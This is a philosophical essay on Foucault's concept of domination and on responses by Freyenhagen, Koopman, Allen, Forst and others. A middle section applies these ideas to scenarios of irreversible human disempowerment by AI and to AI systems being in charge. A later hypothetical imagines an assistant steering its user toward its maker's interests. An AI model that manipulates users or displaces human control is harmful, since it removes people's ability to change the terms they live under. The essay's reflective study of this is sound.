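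Freyenhagen grants that the evidence is inconclusive and chooses the reading he finds more coherent. On this reading, power relations form a continuum with two main dimensions: how far people can resist and act otherwise, and how far they can reverse roles. The continuum runs from open strategic games, where both are unrestricted, to domination, where both are absent, and a relation is worse the closer it is to domination.

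Most relations lie somewhere in between. A university student has less authority than her professor but can ignore his advice, contest a mark or file a complaint, and her rating of the course may affect his promotion. Freyenhagen also says that a marriage is now easier to leave than it was in the nineteenth century, although the roles of men and women in it are typically still rather fixed. So a relation can improve much more on one dimension than on the other.

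Three invented systems illustrate how this works. The first is a video app that recommends what to watch next. The second is a benefits office where software decides who receives money and claimants can appeal to an independent tribunal. The third is the same office without the right to appeal.

| System | Can people resist or act otherwise? | Can they reverse who has the upper hand? |
|---|---|---|
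| Video recommender | Easily, by ignoring it, closing it or using another | Hardly, because the company sets its aims |
| Benefits office with appeal | They can't afford to leave, but they can contest a decision | Sometimes, because the tribunal can overrule the office |
| Benefits office without appeal | Hardly at all | No |

The office with an appeal is better on both dimensions than the office without one. The recommender is also better than the office without an appeal, because its users are much freer and have at least as much chance of reversing roles. Neither comparison requires weighing one dimension against the other.

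Users of the recommender can walk away from it but have almost no say in how it works. Claimants at the office with an appeal can't walk away, but they can sometimes make the office back down. Ranking the two systems requires weighing the ability to leave against influence over the system. Freyenhagen doesn't say how much of one makes up for a lack of the other, so his continuum leaves them unranked. In practice this may not matter much, because a reformer can usually improve each system on its weaker dimension without first deciding which is worse.

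Most people would still worry more about the benefits office, because claimants need the money for food and rent. Neither dimension includes these stakes, but they can be added by considering what a person would lose by refusing. This addition is necessary because, as Foucault says in the interview, even a person under someone's "total power" can still kill himself, jump out of the window or kill the other. If every option counted equally, hardly anyone would lack freedom, so a useful measure has to account for how bad the options are.

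The example of the teacher is more troublesome. A six-year-old can't leave school or change places with the teacher, so on these two dimensions an ordinary classroom is close to domination. Foucault still accepts it, provided the teacher's authority isn't arbitrary or unnecessary. But this condition introduces a different test, whether there is a good reason for the authority. Of two equally strict teachers, one might pass and the other fail, depending on what their rules are for. Foucault doesn't explain who decides what is necessary. Republican political philosophers, who define freedom as the absence of arbitrary power, have tried to, but Freyenhagen defers the question of how Foucault's view relates to theirs.

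### Chains and beliefs

Freyenhagen finds a further distinction in Foucault, which he thinks nobody had noticed, between states of domination and effects of domination. In a state of domination, people's beliefs make little difference because they are constrained either way. Effects of domination arise partly because people accept a power relation as fixed, which makes it more fixed than it would otherwise be.

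Suppose that claimants at the office with an appeal think the software can't make mistakes, so nobody appeals. To an outsider this looks much like the office without an appeal, but telling people that appeals succeed might be enough to solve the problem here, while the other office needs a change in the law. Publicising the right to appeal could show which kind of case it is. If claimants begin to appeal and win, their own belief had been stopping them, but if nobody answers their letters, they were right to think that they had no remedy.

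Freyenhagen doesn't consider whose belief has to change. A wife in 1850 who realised that marriage law was a human invention was no freer to divorce, but if enough voters and legislators had realised it and objected, they could have changed the law. The same marriage was therefore a state of domination for her and partly an effect of domination for the country. A critic who tells one person that her situation isn't inevitable may be right that the country could change it, but still not help her.

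The distinction between domination and power does help explain Foucault's choice of subjects. He wrote mainly about clinics, schools and prisons, though someone who wants to minimise domination might be expected to write about slavery and dictatorship. Freyenhagen answers that nobody needs Foucault's help to see what is wrong with putting a man in chains. People don't contest power when it is hard to notice, so a historian can do more good by writing about it. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the hidden power is objectionable. A good teacher's influence may also go unnoticed, which makes it harder to resist but doesn't show that anyone should resist it.

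### Why domination should be kept to a minimum

The fourth and fifth charges both amount to the question of what is so bad about domination. Freyenhagen answers by appealing to metaethical negativism, the view that something bad can by itself give people sufficient reason to avoid it, without reference to anything good. For example, a person whose hand is on a hot stove does not need a theory of health to have sufficient reason to take it off.

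This is convincing about slavery, where almost everyone agrees. But Freyenhagen's continuum also covers mild cases, and many people would deny that these are bad. A novice who enters a monastery accepts fixed ranks and promises to obey. She may think that constant bargaining over who is in charge would spoil the life she came for. Telling her that domination is an evil won't persuade her if she denies that her life is an example of it.

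Foucault came close to giving her a reason in *An Interview with Michel Foucault* (1980). He told Michael Bess, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he was a moralist in the sense that he believed one of the meanings of human existence, and the source of human freedom, is never to accept anything as "definitive, untouchable, obvious". On this view, relations that people can't change are bad because they take away something that matters to being human. This is an answer, but it is also a positive ideal of the kind that Freyenhagen says Foucault didn't need, so the novice can reasonably ask him to defend it.

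Freyenhagen suggests another answer in a note, where he calls keeping domination to a minimum "our epoch's normative horizon". He means that modern people can't simply drop this value, and that it isn't just Foucault's personal preference. This may explain why Foucault seldom argued for it, but it is a weak justification, because plenty of people in our epoch prefer settled authority. It also fits awkwardly with what Foucault told Bess, since a value that nobody can drop seems rather untouchable. Foucault could reply that people can question a value they can't give up.

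A more modest reason to object to fixed arrangements needs no view about the meaning of human existence. People make mistakes when they set up institutions, and those who suffer from the mistakes are often the first to notice. If they can resist and change the terms, they can correct the mistakes. The novice can agree with this and stay in her monastery, as long as she can leave if the abbess turns out to be cruel. However, the argument needs a separate account of what counts as a mistake, and its objection to a fixed arrangement is weaker the better the arrangement is.

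### Whose domination counts

Reducing the domination of one person can increase the domination of another. Freyenhagen gives the example of forcibly restraining someone to prevent a rape. On Foucault's definition this is domination, because it takes away the attacker's ability to resist, but it prevents something much worse. Freyenhagen infers that Foucault would have treated domination as an evil to minimise, but not to prohibit absolutely. As far as Freyenhagen knows, Foucault never discussed such cases, although he did say that rape should not be permitted.

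That case is easy because the restraint is brief and the attacker provoked it. Comparing whole systems is harder, because "a minimum" implies a total and the continuum ranks only single relations. Damiens, whom the king's executioners tortured to death, could neither resist nor change places with them. Yet *Discipline and Punish* describes the milder punishments that followed as increased domination.

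Freyenhagen explains this by saying that modern punishment affects more people, goes deeper because it works on a person's character as well as their body, and is harder to notice. None of these is one of his two dimensions. To claim that domination rose between 1757 and the 1830s, one would have to decide how many prisoners must be supervised to equal the domination of one man being torn apart, and the theory doesn't help with that comparison. Freyenhagen himself notes that although modern states intervene in more lives, legal protections may have made people less exposed to arbitrary interference than they were under absolute monarchs.

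Foucault might have refused to make this calculation. In a 1983 interview he said that the choice people have to make every day is "to determine which is the main danger". This is practical advice for an activist with limited time. But if one activist most fears the police and another most fears the gangs that the police suppress, they can't use the advice to settle their disagreement.

The total also doesn't show how domination is distributed. Confining a hundred harmless people for life might lower the total if it made everyone else's relations freer. Most people would object that the hundred have a right not to be used this way. Foucault might well have agreed, since in the 1984 interview he connects his aim with the political struggle for respect of rights. But then rights limit what people may do to reduce domination, and he would have to say where those rights come from.

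### Permanent changes that free people

Foucault's general definition of domination also has trouble with some changes for the better. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war, by amending its constitution. The abolitionists wanted the change to be permanent, and they had used military and political means to block slaveholders' options and prevent any reversal. This is almost exactly how Foucault defines a state of domination.

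The word "reversible" can describe either a change or the relations people live in. Freyenhagen's continuum concerns whether people can alter those relations, and a permanent change can make that easier. Learning to read is irreversible, for example, and nobody thinks that it dominates the reader. Abolition was also supposed to be irreversible, but it ended relations that had been frozen. Former slaves could now leave an employer, sue him or organise against him, at least in law.

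Even within a relation, people don't always want roles to be reversible. A defendant shouldn't be able to change places with the judge, but she needs an appeal, a way to have a corrupt judge removed, and a vote on the laws the judge applies. Similarly, the student in Freyenhagen's example contests her marks without becoming the professor. It would be clearer to ask whether the people in a relation can change its terms. Hayward judged suburban zoning by a very similar standard.

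### An irreversible loss of human influence

Forecasts about AI now emphasise irreversibility. Jedlička describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as "an effectively irreversible process" in which institutions slowly cease to serve human interests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. In extreme cases, people might never recover this capacity. Because the definition includes resetting goals, this loss is close to what Foucault condemned, since people could no longer change the terms they live under.

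*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence from having lost it for good. It represents people's influence at a given time as a number from 0 to 1, and treats the probability of permanent loss separately. People can therefore have a low score without the loss being permanent, and permanent loss can be likely before it has happened. Permanent disempowerment requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they will never again have a realistic way to restore it.

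An irreversible loss of influence is a much stronger condition than domination in Foucault's sense. The wives he described were dominated, yet later generations changed the law. He also expected resistance in states of domination, and thought the difficulty was knowing where it would develop, for example in a union or a political party. After an irreversible loss of influence, resistance could no longer succeed anywhere. That looks like the worst possible case by Foucault's standard, but the standard applies only if somebody dominates somebody else.

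For Foucault, power relations hold between people. He separates them from "capacity", the ability to use, change or destroy things, and writes that when we speak of mechanisms of power, we suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others". If a few owners or officials directed the AI systems and nobody else could change what they did, this would be a familiar kind of domination, with AI as the means.

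The defence is harder to apply if the AI systems themselves were in charge. Foucault requires some freedom on both sides of a power relation, so an AI system would have to be a subject that could act otherwise, and his theory doesn't settle whether any machine is one. His followers could drop this requirement for the dominant side, since a person left with no options is no better off if a machine, rather than a human, removed them. They would then need to explain why a flood doesn't dominate the people it traps. One difference is that an AI system can respond to what people do and steer their next move, which fits Foucault's definition of power as action on the actions of others.

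In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no dominant party, since even the executives who hand over decisions eventually lose their influence. Freyenhagen's continuum treats a total lack of freedom as the extreme case of domination, so it avoids the odd result that completely powerless people have escaped from power relations. But unlike the slave in chains, the people in this scenario might have no master. Foucault came nearest to such a world when he said that he could imagine societies that regulate the control of conduct so thoroughly that "the game is already over", but he was still imagining people who control other people.

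Foucault's followers could extend the idea of domination to cover any arrangement that leaves people unable to change the terms on which they live, whether or not anyone imposes those terms. This would be reasonable, but the objection would then concern what people have lost rather than what one party does to another. Anyone who extends the idea this way would need to explain why that loss is bad and whether it counts as a harm.

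The distinction between states and effects of domination carries over more easily. Some managers may hand decisions to AI only because they believe that everyone eventually will, and they could stop if they changed their minds. Others may know that nothing is inevitable, but also that their firm will lose its customers if it alone keeps people in charge. Each of these latter firms is close to a state of domination, while a legislature that could bind all of them still has a choice. So before calling the process irreversible, one should ask who would have to act to reverse it. The wording of forecasters' warnings also matters, because legislators have little reason to try anything if they hear that human influence is bound to disappear, but have a reason to hurry if they hear that it will soon be too late to act.

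## The defence that critique can work without a standard

Freyenhagen thinks Foucault had a standard, which was to keep domination to a minimum. Other defenders think he didn't need one. They argue that a critic can show that an arrangement isn't inevitable, or help the people fighting it, and leave others to decide what would be better.

### Opening up choices

In 1984 Foucault said that "problematization" was the notion common to all his work. He used the word both for the way people come to treat something as a problem that needs an answer and for the historian's attempt to make the accepted answer questionable again. In *Two uses of genealogy*, the philosopher Colin Koopman (2009) takes Foucault's remark about his work at face value, although Foucault may only have been trying to make separate projects look like a single plan.

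In the history of the prison, confinement under a timetable was one answer to the problem of how to reform a lawbreaker's character. Knowing the problem as well as the answer lets a person ask whether punishment should reform character at all, rather than only argue about better timetables.

The argument is that people don't weigh alternatives to a practice they believe to be necessary. A history that shows the practice isn't necessary gives them a choice they didn't know they had, and the historian needn't say which option is best. According to Mascaretti, Koopman thinks this answers Fraser's charge of genetic fallacy, because a genealogist who only points out dangers doesn't infer from a practice's origins that it is wrong. Foucault said in 1983 that he saw no relation between genesis and validity.

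Philosophers usually think that genealogy either vindicates a practice or unmasks it. Lorenzini (2022) argues in *On possibilising genealogy* that this division hides a further dimension, which he calls possibilising.

But good arrangements are contingent too. Women's right to vote is as much an accident of history as the prison, and a historian who shows this has given people the choice of abolishing that right. A practice with a contingent origin can also be hard to change. The layout of the English keyboard could have been different, but millions of typists have now learned it. Olson's *Genealogy, Cryptonormativity, Interpretation* describes genealogy as tracing closure as well as possibility in our relation with the past, so a good genealogist may have to report that an option is no longer available.

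### Dangers and experiments

Koopman's genealogist does give some guidance by pointing out dangers. Foucault said his point was "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous". His example was the campaign against mental hospitals in the 1960s and 1970s. The sociologist Robert Castel had criticised what followed the campaign. Foucault agreed with him, but denied that the hospitals had been better or that the campaign had been a mistake. He thought the danger had been in the hospitals at the time and had since moved elsewhere.

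Mascaretti rightly objects that "danger" is a value-laden word, and asks why power is dangerous and to whom. Someone can call petrol flammable without caring whether anything burns, but calling it dangerous implies that a fire would be bad. Koopman can fairly say that a danger isn't yet a wrong, and that a critic can warn people before reaching a verdict, but the critic must already have some idea of what would count as damage.

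Koopman (2010), in *Revising Foucault*, also explains what people might do with their new choices. He thinks Habermas misread Foucault as saying that modern power had eliminated freedom, which would leave people hoping for a liberation that could never come. In Koopman's reading, power and freedom are "reciprocal but incompatible". Each needs the other, yet modern institutions try to keep them separate. He compares this to medicine, which separates health from illness but needs illness to recognise health. If neither power nor freedom can eliminate the other, liberation is the wrong aim, and Koopman recommends experimenting with new ways of combining the two.

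A school might experiment, for instance, by letting pupils write some of the rules. To judge whether the experiment worked, the staff have to decide what they wanted from it. They might have wanted quieter corridors, happier pupils or pupils who argue back, and the experiment could succeed by one of these measures and fail by another.

Mascaretti reports that Koopman would answer this by combining genealogy with ideas from Habermas and from pragmatism, a philosophy that judges ideas by how they work in practice. Genealogists would find the problems, and other philosophers would help to judge the solutions. This division of labour is fair, and it protects Foucault from the complaint that his books don't do everything. However, genealogy can then do without a standard only because the other philosophers supply one.

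### Serving people who already resist

Near the start of *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault says that he learned about prisons less from history than from the present. Prisoners in several countries had recognised, without a philosopher's help, that something was wrong, and had been rebelling against cold and overcrowding, but also against model prisons and tranquillisers.

Foucault traced the history of this idea in "What Is Critique?", a lecture to French philosophers in May 1978. He argued that as European authorities directed more of people's lives from the fifteenth century onwards, people began to ask how not to be governed like that, by those people and with those sacrifices. Some went back to Scripture to dispute what the Church taught. Foucault called this attitude critique. It means refusing to be governed in a particular way, without necessarily rejecting government altogether.

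On this view, people who resist already have their reasons, but they lack knowledge of how the institution works and where it is weak. A critic can provide this knowledge without proving to them that they ought to resist, just as a locksmith can help a woman who is locked out of her house without proving to her that she ought to go in.

A critic who helps people resist does need to know whether their resistance is justified, though. In 1959 officials in Prince Edward County, Virginia, closed the public schools rather than obey a court order to teach black and white children together, and kept them closed until 1964. The white parents who supported them were also refusing to be governed like that. A critic who serves whoever resists would have to show these parents where the federal courts were weak. A defender of Foucault will probably reply that the parents were protecting their own domination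 of their black neighbours. This is a good reply, but it relies on Freyenhagen's criterion, so the defender is using a standard again.

Foucault faced a similar difficulty. He visited Iran twice in the autumn of 1978 and wrote admiringly, for an Italian newspaper, about the protests against the Shah. By the following spring, the new Islamic government was executing people after summary trials, and women had marched against compulsory veiling. He then called for intransigence when power violates the universal, though he also said that one should be "respectful when a singularity revolts". This position lets him support a revolt and oppose the government it produces. It is less useful to an Iranian deciding whether to join, who needs to ask beforehand what the leaders want.

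Gamez (2016), in *Foucault against Ethics*, defends Foucault's engagement with Iran and rejects the demand for a normative framework. He argues that people give one another reasons in a plural arena full of conflict, and that critics who accuse Foucault of nihilism have taken the politics out of that arena. He may well be right that there is no neutral judge of these reasons. But the women who marched and the clerics who opposed them both gave reasons, and someone who wants to take a side has to find some of them better than others.

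### Mascaretti's three limits

Mascaretti defends Foucault but ends by listing three limits of his approach. Two of them are its appeal to a universal and its lack of any way to choose between responses to a danger, although Foucault admitted that the responses are "not equally dangerous".

The third limit concerns the need to argue for a cause. Political struggles affect people who have no direct part in them, and Mascaretti thinks a movement succeeds only if it wins these people over by explaining its values. Taxpayers, for example, need reasons to want better prisons, even if prisoners may not. Foucault seems to have come to agree. In a late remark that Mascaretti quotes, he said he was "a little bit irritated" by an attitude he had long held himself, that critics should denounce things and leave others to work out the laws.

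Mascaretti also discusses Mark Kelly, an interpreter of Foucault who goes further than Foucault himself. Kelly holds that human beings are resistant by nature, so they don't need a norm to side with resistance. Mascaretti objects that people are free only in the minimal sense that they can act otherwise. It doesn't follow that they will resist, and many never do.

### Foucault as a sceptic

In *Um cético contemporâneo* ("A contemporary sceptic"), an article in the Brazilian journal *Revista Estudos Políticos*, Victor Garcia (2026) defends Foucault by claiming less for him than his other defenders do. Garcia thinks an ambiguity in the word "normative" has confused the dispute. It can mean telling people what to do, basing such advice on a general theory of human nature, reason or history, or offering, as Habermas does, a procedure for testing whether everyone affected could accept a norm.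 On Garcia's reading, Foucault sometimes gives advice but refuses to provide either the theory or the procedure.

Garcia uses Foucault's findings about the prison to argue that advice can do without a standard. According to Foucault, prisons fail to reduce crime, supply the authorities with useful delinquents and divide the working class. Garcia thinks these findings are more than enough for a critique, without the added claim that human beings are essentially free.

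This is true for readers who want less crime and a united working class. An employer who fears strikes might read the same list and count the last item in the prison's favour. Garcia accepts something like this about discipline, which he calls desirable from the point of view of those who need obedient bodies and a problem for those it subjects. The facts amount to a critique only from the second point of view, and Garcia's sceptic can't say why an undecided reader should adopt it.

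Garcia also explains how a sceptic can appeal, as Foucault did, to the rights of the governed. These are limits that people have won from governments through struggle. Their content depends on the circumstances, but every government should have such limits. That last claim is a fairly demanding general principle, so Garcia's Foucault is a less thorough sceptic than he appears.

A thorough sceptic might not resist anything. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who doubted that anyone could prove one way of life better than another, recommended following the laws and customs of one's country. Doubt about foundations weakens the cases for and against the prison equally. Garcia would answer that critique doesn't start from doubt, because a genealogist can identify a relation of power only when the people under it are already inventing ways to resist. If so, genealogists can say nothing about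 power that works too well for anyone to resist, which is the kind Fraser's disciplined society was meant to illustrate.

Garcia grants that there may be no satisfactory answer to Habermas's charge of relativism. When someone at Berkeley asked Foucault why anyone should believe him, Foucault replied that there was no reason to. Garcia calls this the only possible answer, because the question assumes that some reason must convince everybody for all time. But the questioner may have wanted only a reason that would convince him, and Foucault could have offered many from his archives.

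### Institutions that teach people to criticise

Schubert, a German political theorist, thinks most defenders have solved the wrong problem. They rely on Foucault's late definition of power, which guarantees only that people can act differently. A harder question is whether people can criticise the influences that made them who they are.

Schubert's example is the modern economy, in which employers want staff who are creative, responsible for themselves and willing to challenge inefficient rules. An employee who challenges a pointless procedure is acting freely, but she is also doing what the firm hopes for. Schubert uses "freedom as critique" only for the further ability to ask how one came to want to be this kind of person. People have to learn this ability, and whether they do depends on how society forms them.

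Schubert therefore asks for freedom that is "modally robust", meaning that it would survive a change in circumstances. The idea comes from republican philosophers, who point out that the subjects of a kindly dictator enjoy their liberties only as long as he stays kind. For the same reason, Schubert wants institutions to secure people's capacity for criticism, so that it doesn't depend on whether they happened to meet a good teacher. Schools could, for example, teach pupils how sexism and racism shape what they think of themselves. This breaks with the anarchist side of Foucault, because it means some kinds of government make people freer.

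A school that teaches criticism still shapes its pupils, and a government could easily design lessons in criticism that never mention the government. Schubert accepts that no one can escape being shaped, but answers that critics must keep examining everything, including their own criticism. In practice, one could check whether pupils ever criticise the lessons and whether anything changes when they do.

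Schubert is only partly one of these defenders, because he rejects Habermas's universal foundations but accepts that critique needs a standard. He says that institutions ought to cultivate the capacity for critique, and he offers that capacity as a normative basis for democracy. Parents in a strict religious community may think it more important for their children to be faithful than to be critical, so Schubert needs to justify his standard to them.

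### A standard with a history

The feminist philosopher Amy Allen, in *The Politics of Our Selves*, tries to keep both Foucault's account of power and a Habermasian account of justification. She starts from a dispute between two other feminists, Seyla Benhabib and Judith Butler. Benhabib argued that women's emancipation makes no sense without a self that can strive for autonomy. Butler replied that power forms the self, including the critic's, and that claiming to judge from outside power may be a way of exercising it. Fraser thought there was no need to choose between the two views, since a society can form people and also give them the ability to criticise it.

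Allen agrees with Fraser but thinks the two views are harder to combine than Fraser supposed. Habermas thinks a claim to validity must reach beyond its own time and place, but nobody can be sure that it does if power shapes the people who argue and the terms they argue in. Allen therefore proposes a weaker version of Habermas's theory, in which people should still justify norms to one another in discussion, but the belief that such justification can reach beyond every context is itself a product of late modernity.

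Allen concedes to the critics that critique needs justification, that Foucault's work doesn't provide enough of it, and that Habermas's does. But she rejects Habermas's claim that the justification must hold everywhere. Fraser had never insisted on that, so she could accept Allen's position as an answer to her question, while Habermas would still find it too weak.

The weaker standard works well enough among people who share it. It is less useful against someone who prefers obedience to discussion, because Allen can't tell him that history was bound to prove him wrong. But Habermas's stronger claim wouldn't necessarily persuade him either, so giving up that claim may have weakened her position less than it seems.

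Allen also questions the hope that genealogy will free people by informing them. Butler had argued that people depend on recognition from others and prefer demeaning recognition to none. A woman may understand that her role as a dutiful wife is unfair and contingent, and still cling to it because she doesn't know who she would be without it. Learning more about the role's history won't help her much. Allen thinks the way out is collective experiments and political change, which could offer her another identity.

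### Someone who knows and doesn't mind

Suppose a man lets an AI assistant write his messages, plan his week and make most of his decisions. He remembers managing without it, he knows people who still do, and he is happy as he is.

A follower of Koopman can't teach him that his dependence is contingent, because he already knows that. She could warn him that the company might raise the price or withdraw the product, which he would presumably dislike. She could also suggest that he try a month without the assistant as an experiment. If he does and then goes back to using it, she has no further objection of her own.

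A critic who writes for people already resisting has nothing to offer him, but might be more useful to his sister, who is tired of receiving messages he didn't write. Garcia's sceptic would listen carefully to both siblings but would have no general principle for deciding between them.

Schubert could object even if the man never regrets anything. He would ask whether the man could notice if the assistant began to steer him towards whatever suited its maker, find out how it worked and change his habits. If so, the man's contentment deserves respect, but if he has lost that ability, he is like the subject of the kindly dictator. The man might answer that he accepts the risk, and Schubert would then have to explain why the ability matters more than the convenience.

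Allen would ask why he is content. He may be clinging to the assistant because it gives him approval he gets from nobody else, and if so, knowing about the dependence won't weaken it. But his contentment alone doesn't show this. He may instead have an illness that leaves him too tired to do these things himself. If he gives a reason like that, Allen has to accept it or offer him a better one.

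## Forst's account of power as the giving of reasons

Rainer Forst, a political philosopher in Frankfurt who works partly in Habermas's tradition, argues that all power over people works by giving them reasons, so offering someone a better reason can be an exercise of power. He presented the idea in a working paper, *Noumenal Power* (Forst 2013), and revised it for a journal article with the same title (Forst 2015). In his definition, A has power over B if A can motivate B to think or do something that B would not otherwise have thought or done. B must be motivated by a reason that B accepts, though it may be a terrible one, and must respond as A intended.

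"Noumenal" comes from the Greek *nous*, meaning "mind". Kant used it for things as they are in themselves, which nobody can know, but Forst uses it for what exists in people's thoughts.

Forst's definition is deliberately neutral. Unlike Lukes's 1974 definition, it covers a good teacher's power as well as a tyrant's. It lets one ask first how people get their way and then whether they ought to. Foucault's critics complained that he had no way to answer the second question.

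### Threats, seduction and force

When a robber points a gun at a shopkeeper and tells her to open the till, he gives her a reason, in Forst's terms. She accepts it if she believes he will shoot. She thinks the gun makes it sensible to hand over the money, but not that he is entitled to it. She is still acting, because she could refuse.

Forst also counts seduction as power. A salesman might flatter a customer until she wants a car she can't afford. She then has a reason to buy it that seems good enough at the time, even if she would be embarrassed to state it. Speeches, expert advice, orders and ideological views of the world can all supply such reasons. Some people accept them after careful thought, and others almost blindly, for example by conforming to ideas about how a woman should behave.

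Forst distinguishes power from sheer force. If two guards handcuff a man and carry him out, he doesn't do anything, and Forst compares him to a stone or a tree that somebody moves. Foucault excluded the slave in chains from power relations on similar grounds.

Forst gives the example of a kidnapper, who has power over a family as long as they believe his threats and feel they have to pay. If they refuse, or the hostage laughs at him, he can still kill the hostage, but he has failed to make anyone do what he wanted. Similarly, people may welcome a tank as a liberator, fear it, or regard it as an enemy and no longer fear it. The tank has the same guns in each case, but it has power over people only if they let it guide what they do.

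Forst's account explains well how a government with a large army can suddenly lose control. It is less helpful on why such governments usually keep control, since people mostly fear tanks because tanks can kill them. Forst can accept this because he excludes very little from his definition of power. When guards beat one protester, they usually frighten the others, and he counts that effect as power. He excludes only the physical act, considered apart from its effect on anyone's mind.

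Even this limited exclusion is controversial. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Pablo Gilabert wants a definition that includes acts of destruction. Forst (2018) replies to his critics in *Noumenal power revisited* that people may call physical force "power", as in "horsepower", but that he wants to explain social power. His narrower definition is reasonable if the aim is to explain obedience, but someone studying what people can lose needs the wider one, because a man in handcuffs has lost his power-to even though nobody has given him a reason.

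### Habits and feelings

In *The Seductive Force of ‘Noumenal Power’*, Susen (2018) objects that Forst overrates conscious thought and neglects the body and the unconscious. Susen argues that power works mainly through bodily habits that people acquire and use without reflection.

Forst replies that power always produces reasons, but often by means other than reasoning. People may not know how they came to hold a belief, and may hold it more firmly because they don't know. He reads Foucault's histories of discipline in the same way, because trained people also learn to classify themselves, for instance as normal or deviant. Feelings are also about something, as in Forst's example from Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest*, in which a husband controls his young wife by encouraging her fear of a ghost. She knows what she is afraid of, even if she doesn't understand why the fear affects her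 so strongly.

Forst also argues, against Foucault's followers, that if discipline acted on bodies without affecting thought, genealogy would be pointless, because nobody can remove a reflex by explaining its history. This is a strong argument, but it shows only that some of the power Foucault described works through thought. A former soldier, for example, may jump to attention at a shout long after he has stopped believing that he owes anyone obedience. Forst could reply that the habit contains an implicit belief, but if every habit contains one, it is hard to see what could count against his claim.

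Susen makes a related complaint about the word "noumenal", which he thinks adds nothing if all social power is noumenal. Forst answers that his theory still excludes sheer violence, and that its main use is to distinguish the many ways of influencing people's minds. He lists love, admiration, self-interest, convention, religious upbringing, fear and despair among the reasons for accepting a patriarch's authority. A critic who refutes only the religious reason leaves the others in place. The need for recognition that Allen described may be another reason.

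### The village that fell asleep

In *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?*, Besch (2020) argues that Forst's claim that power is noumenal is either trivial or false, depending on what "noumenal" means. If it means only that power affects people's minds or motives, the claim is trivial, because a bowl of strawberries also does this when it gives people a reason to eat more. If it means that the powerful must persuade people by argument, the claim is false, because robbers have power over their victims without arguing with them.

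On a third reading, which fits most of what Forst writes, exercising power means getting other people to act intentionally, for some reason of their own, by any effective method, including threats, bribes and smiles as well as arguments. Besch's counterexample is a ruler who wants the villagers off the streets after midnight but doesn't want them to know it. He secretly drugs the water supply, and by midnight they are all asleep at home. The ruler has got what he wanted, but no villager has accepted a reason for staying in, or even decided to stay in.

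Forst would probably classify the drug as physical force, like the handcuffs. Besch anticipates this reply and finds it implausible. If the ruler had needed to persuade the villagers, he would have had less power.

The charge of triviality is the weaker half of the dilemma. Forst is talking about one person deliberately changing another's reasons, which strawberries cannot do because they have no intentions. A fairly obvious point can also be useful if investigators tend to count weapons and forget to ask why people obey. But Besch is right about the village, so Forst's theory covers many, though not all, kinds of power over people. This limits its use as a research method. An investigator who looked only for the reasons that villagers accepted would see that everyone sleeps well and miss the power over them.

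### Two senses of "justification"

Forst uses the word "justification" in two senses, and he admits that he should have explained this better. In the descriptive sense, a justification is any reason that people accept, even if it is false or cruel. In the normative sense, it is a reason that deserves to be accepted. When he writes that power rests on justifications, he means the descriptive sense. A wife may obey her husband because she believes that God put men in charge of families. Her belief explains his power over her, but it doesn't show that he ought to have it.

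Susen calls the search for a neutral concept of power "both naïve and deceptive", because every theorist writes from some position in society. Forst points out that Susen also counts legitimate rule as a form of power. Anyone who thinks power can be legitimate or illegitimate needs a word for what the two have in common. This answers the objection to a neutral definition, though a theorist's position may still influence which cases he notices.

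The two senses let Forst use one theory both to describe a society and to judge it. To describe it, he would find out which justifications people accept and who can influence them. He uses "rule" for power that rests on a comprehensive set of beliefs, such as a religion, that gives a society a stable order. Rule can be good or bad. To judge it, he asks whether its justifications are good and whether the people living under it can challenge them.

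For Forst, domination is rule without adequate justification. It usually lasts because people can't easily question it, either because it seems natural or because they would face serious threats. He adds that domination exists where people lack proper ways to demand and test justifications. A governor who makes sensible decisions but answers to nobody therefore dominates the people he governs.

Forst's account helps with Lukes's problem of the contented housekeeper, because the critic doesn't need a theory of her real interests. He can ask what reasons the family gave her for serving them, whether they could defend those reasons to her as an equal, and whether she was ever able to ask. If they taught her that people of her birth exist to serve, he can judge that a bad reason whatever she wants. However, she may say that she has thought about the arrangement and likes it for her own reasons.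 He then has to believe her or explain why her thinking doesn't count, which is a smaller version of Lukes's problem.

### Reciprocity and generality

Forst develops two tests for a good justification, reciprocity and generality, in *The Right to Justification*. Reciprocity means that people may not claim for themselves what they deny to others in the same position, and may not simply assume that others share their values or interests. Generality means that everyone subject to a rule must be able to share the reasons for it, so nobody's objections may be left out.

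Suppose a trumpeter and a drummer share a house. The trumpeter proposes that she may practise in the evenings and the drummer may not. This fails the test of reciprocity, because she claims a freedom that she denies him. If she replies that drums are louder, that supports a rule about noise, which would apply to her too. If she says instead that silence would be good for his soul, she also fails the test, because she is putting her idea of a good life in place of his.

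Next, the two musicians agree that they may both practise until midnight. This agreement is reciprocal between them, but it fails the test of generality because they did not ask the nurse, who gets up at five.

Finally, all three consider letting the musicians practise until nine. The nurse could then sleep, and the musicians would have their evenings. If the drummer still rejects any limit on noise, his housemates can point out that he complains about the nurse's alarm clock. His objection fails because he wants a protection that he won't give her. The tests therefore give a veto only to people whose objections are themselves reciprocal and general.

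The tests of reciprocity and generality are better for excluding bad rules than for choosing the best one. They don't settle, for example, whether practice should stop at nine or half past nine. There are reasons for both times, and the housemates may have to vote.

The argument from these tests to a right has four steps:

1. Someone who says that a rule binds other people claims that each of them, and all of them, have reason to follow it.
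2. To support this claim, she needs reasons that pass the tests of reciprocity and generality.
3. She can't be sure by herself that her reasons pass, because other people may have objections she hasn't thought of.
4. So the people subject to the rule must be able to demand reasons for it, and to reject it if there are no good ones.

Forst calls this the right to justification. In politics, it means that people should help make the rules they live under and have institutions where they can question those rules. Azmanova (2018), in *Relational, structural and systemic forms of power*, calls it a "meta-right" because people rely on it whenever they claim any other right.

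In an early formulation that Azmanova quotes, Forst's right to justification protects people from any treatment for which there are no adequate reasons. It would therefore protect the villagers whose ruler drugged their water, although his power over them wasn't noumenal. Because Forst's moral principle is broader than his theory of power, Besch's counterexample damages the principle less than the theory.

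The last step of the argument is the weakest. The first three steps show what the trumpeter needs if she wants to justify a rule, but not why she owes anyone a justification, since she could lock her door and play.

### Whether power implies a right to reasons

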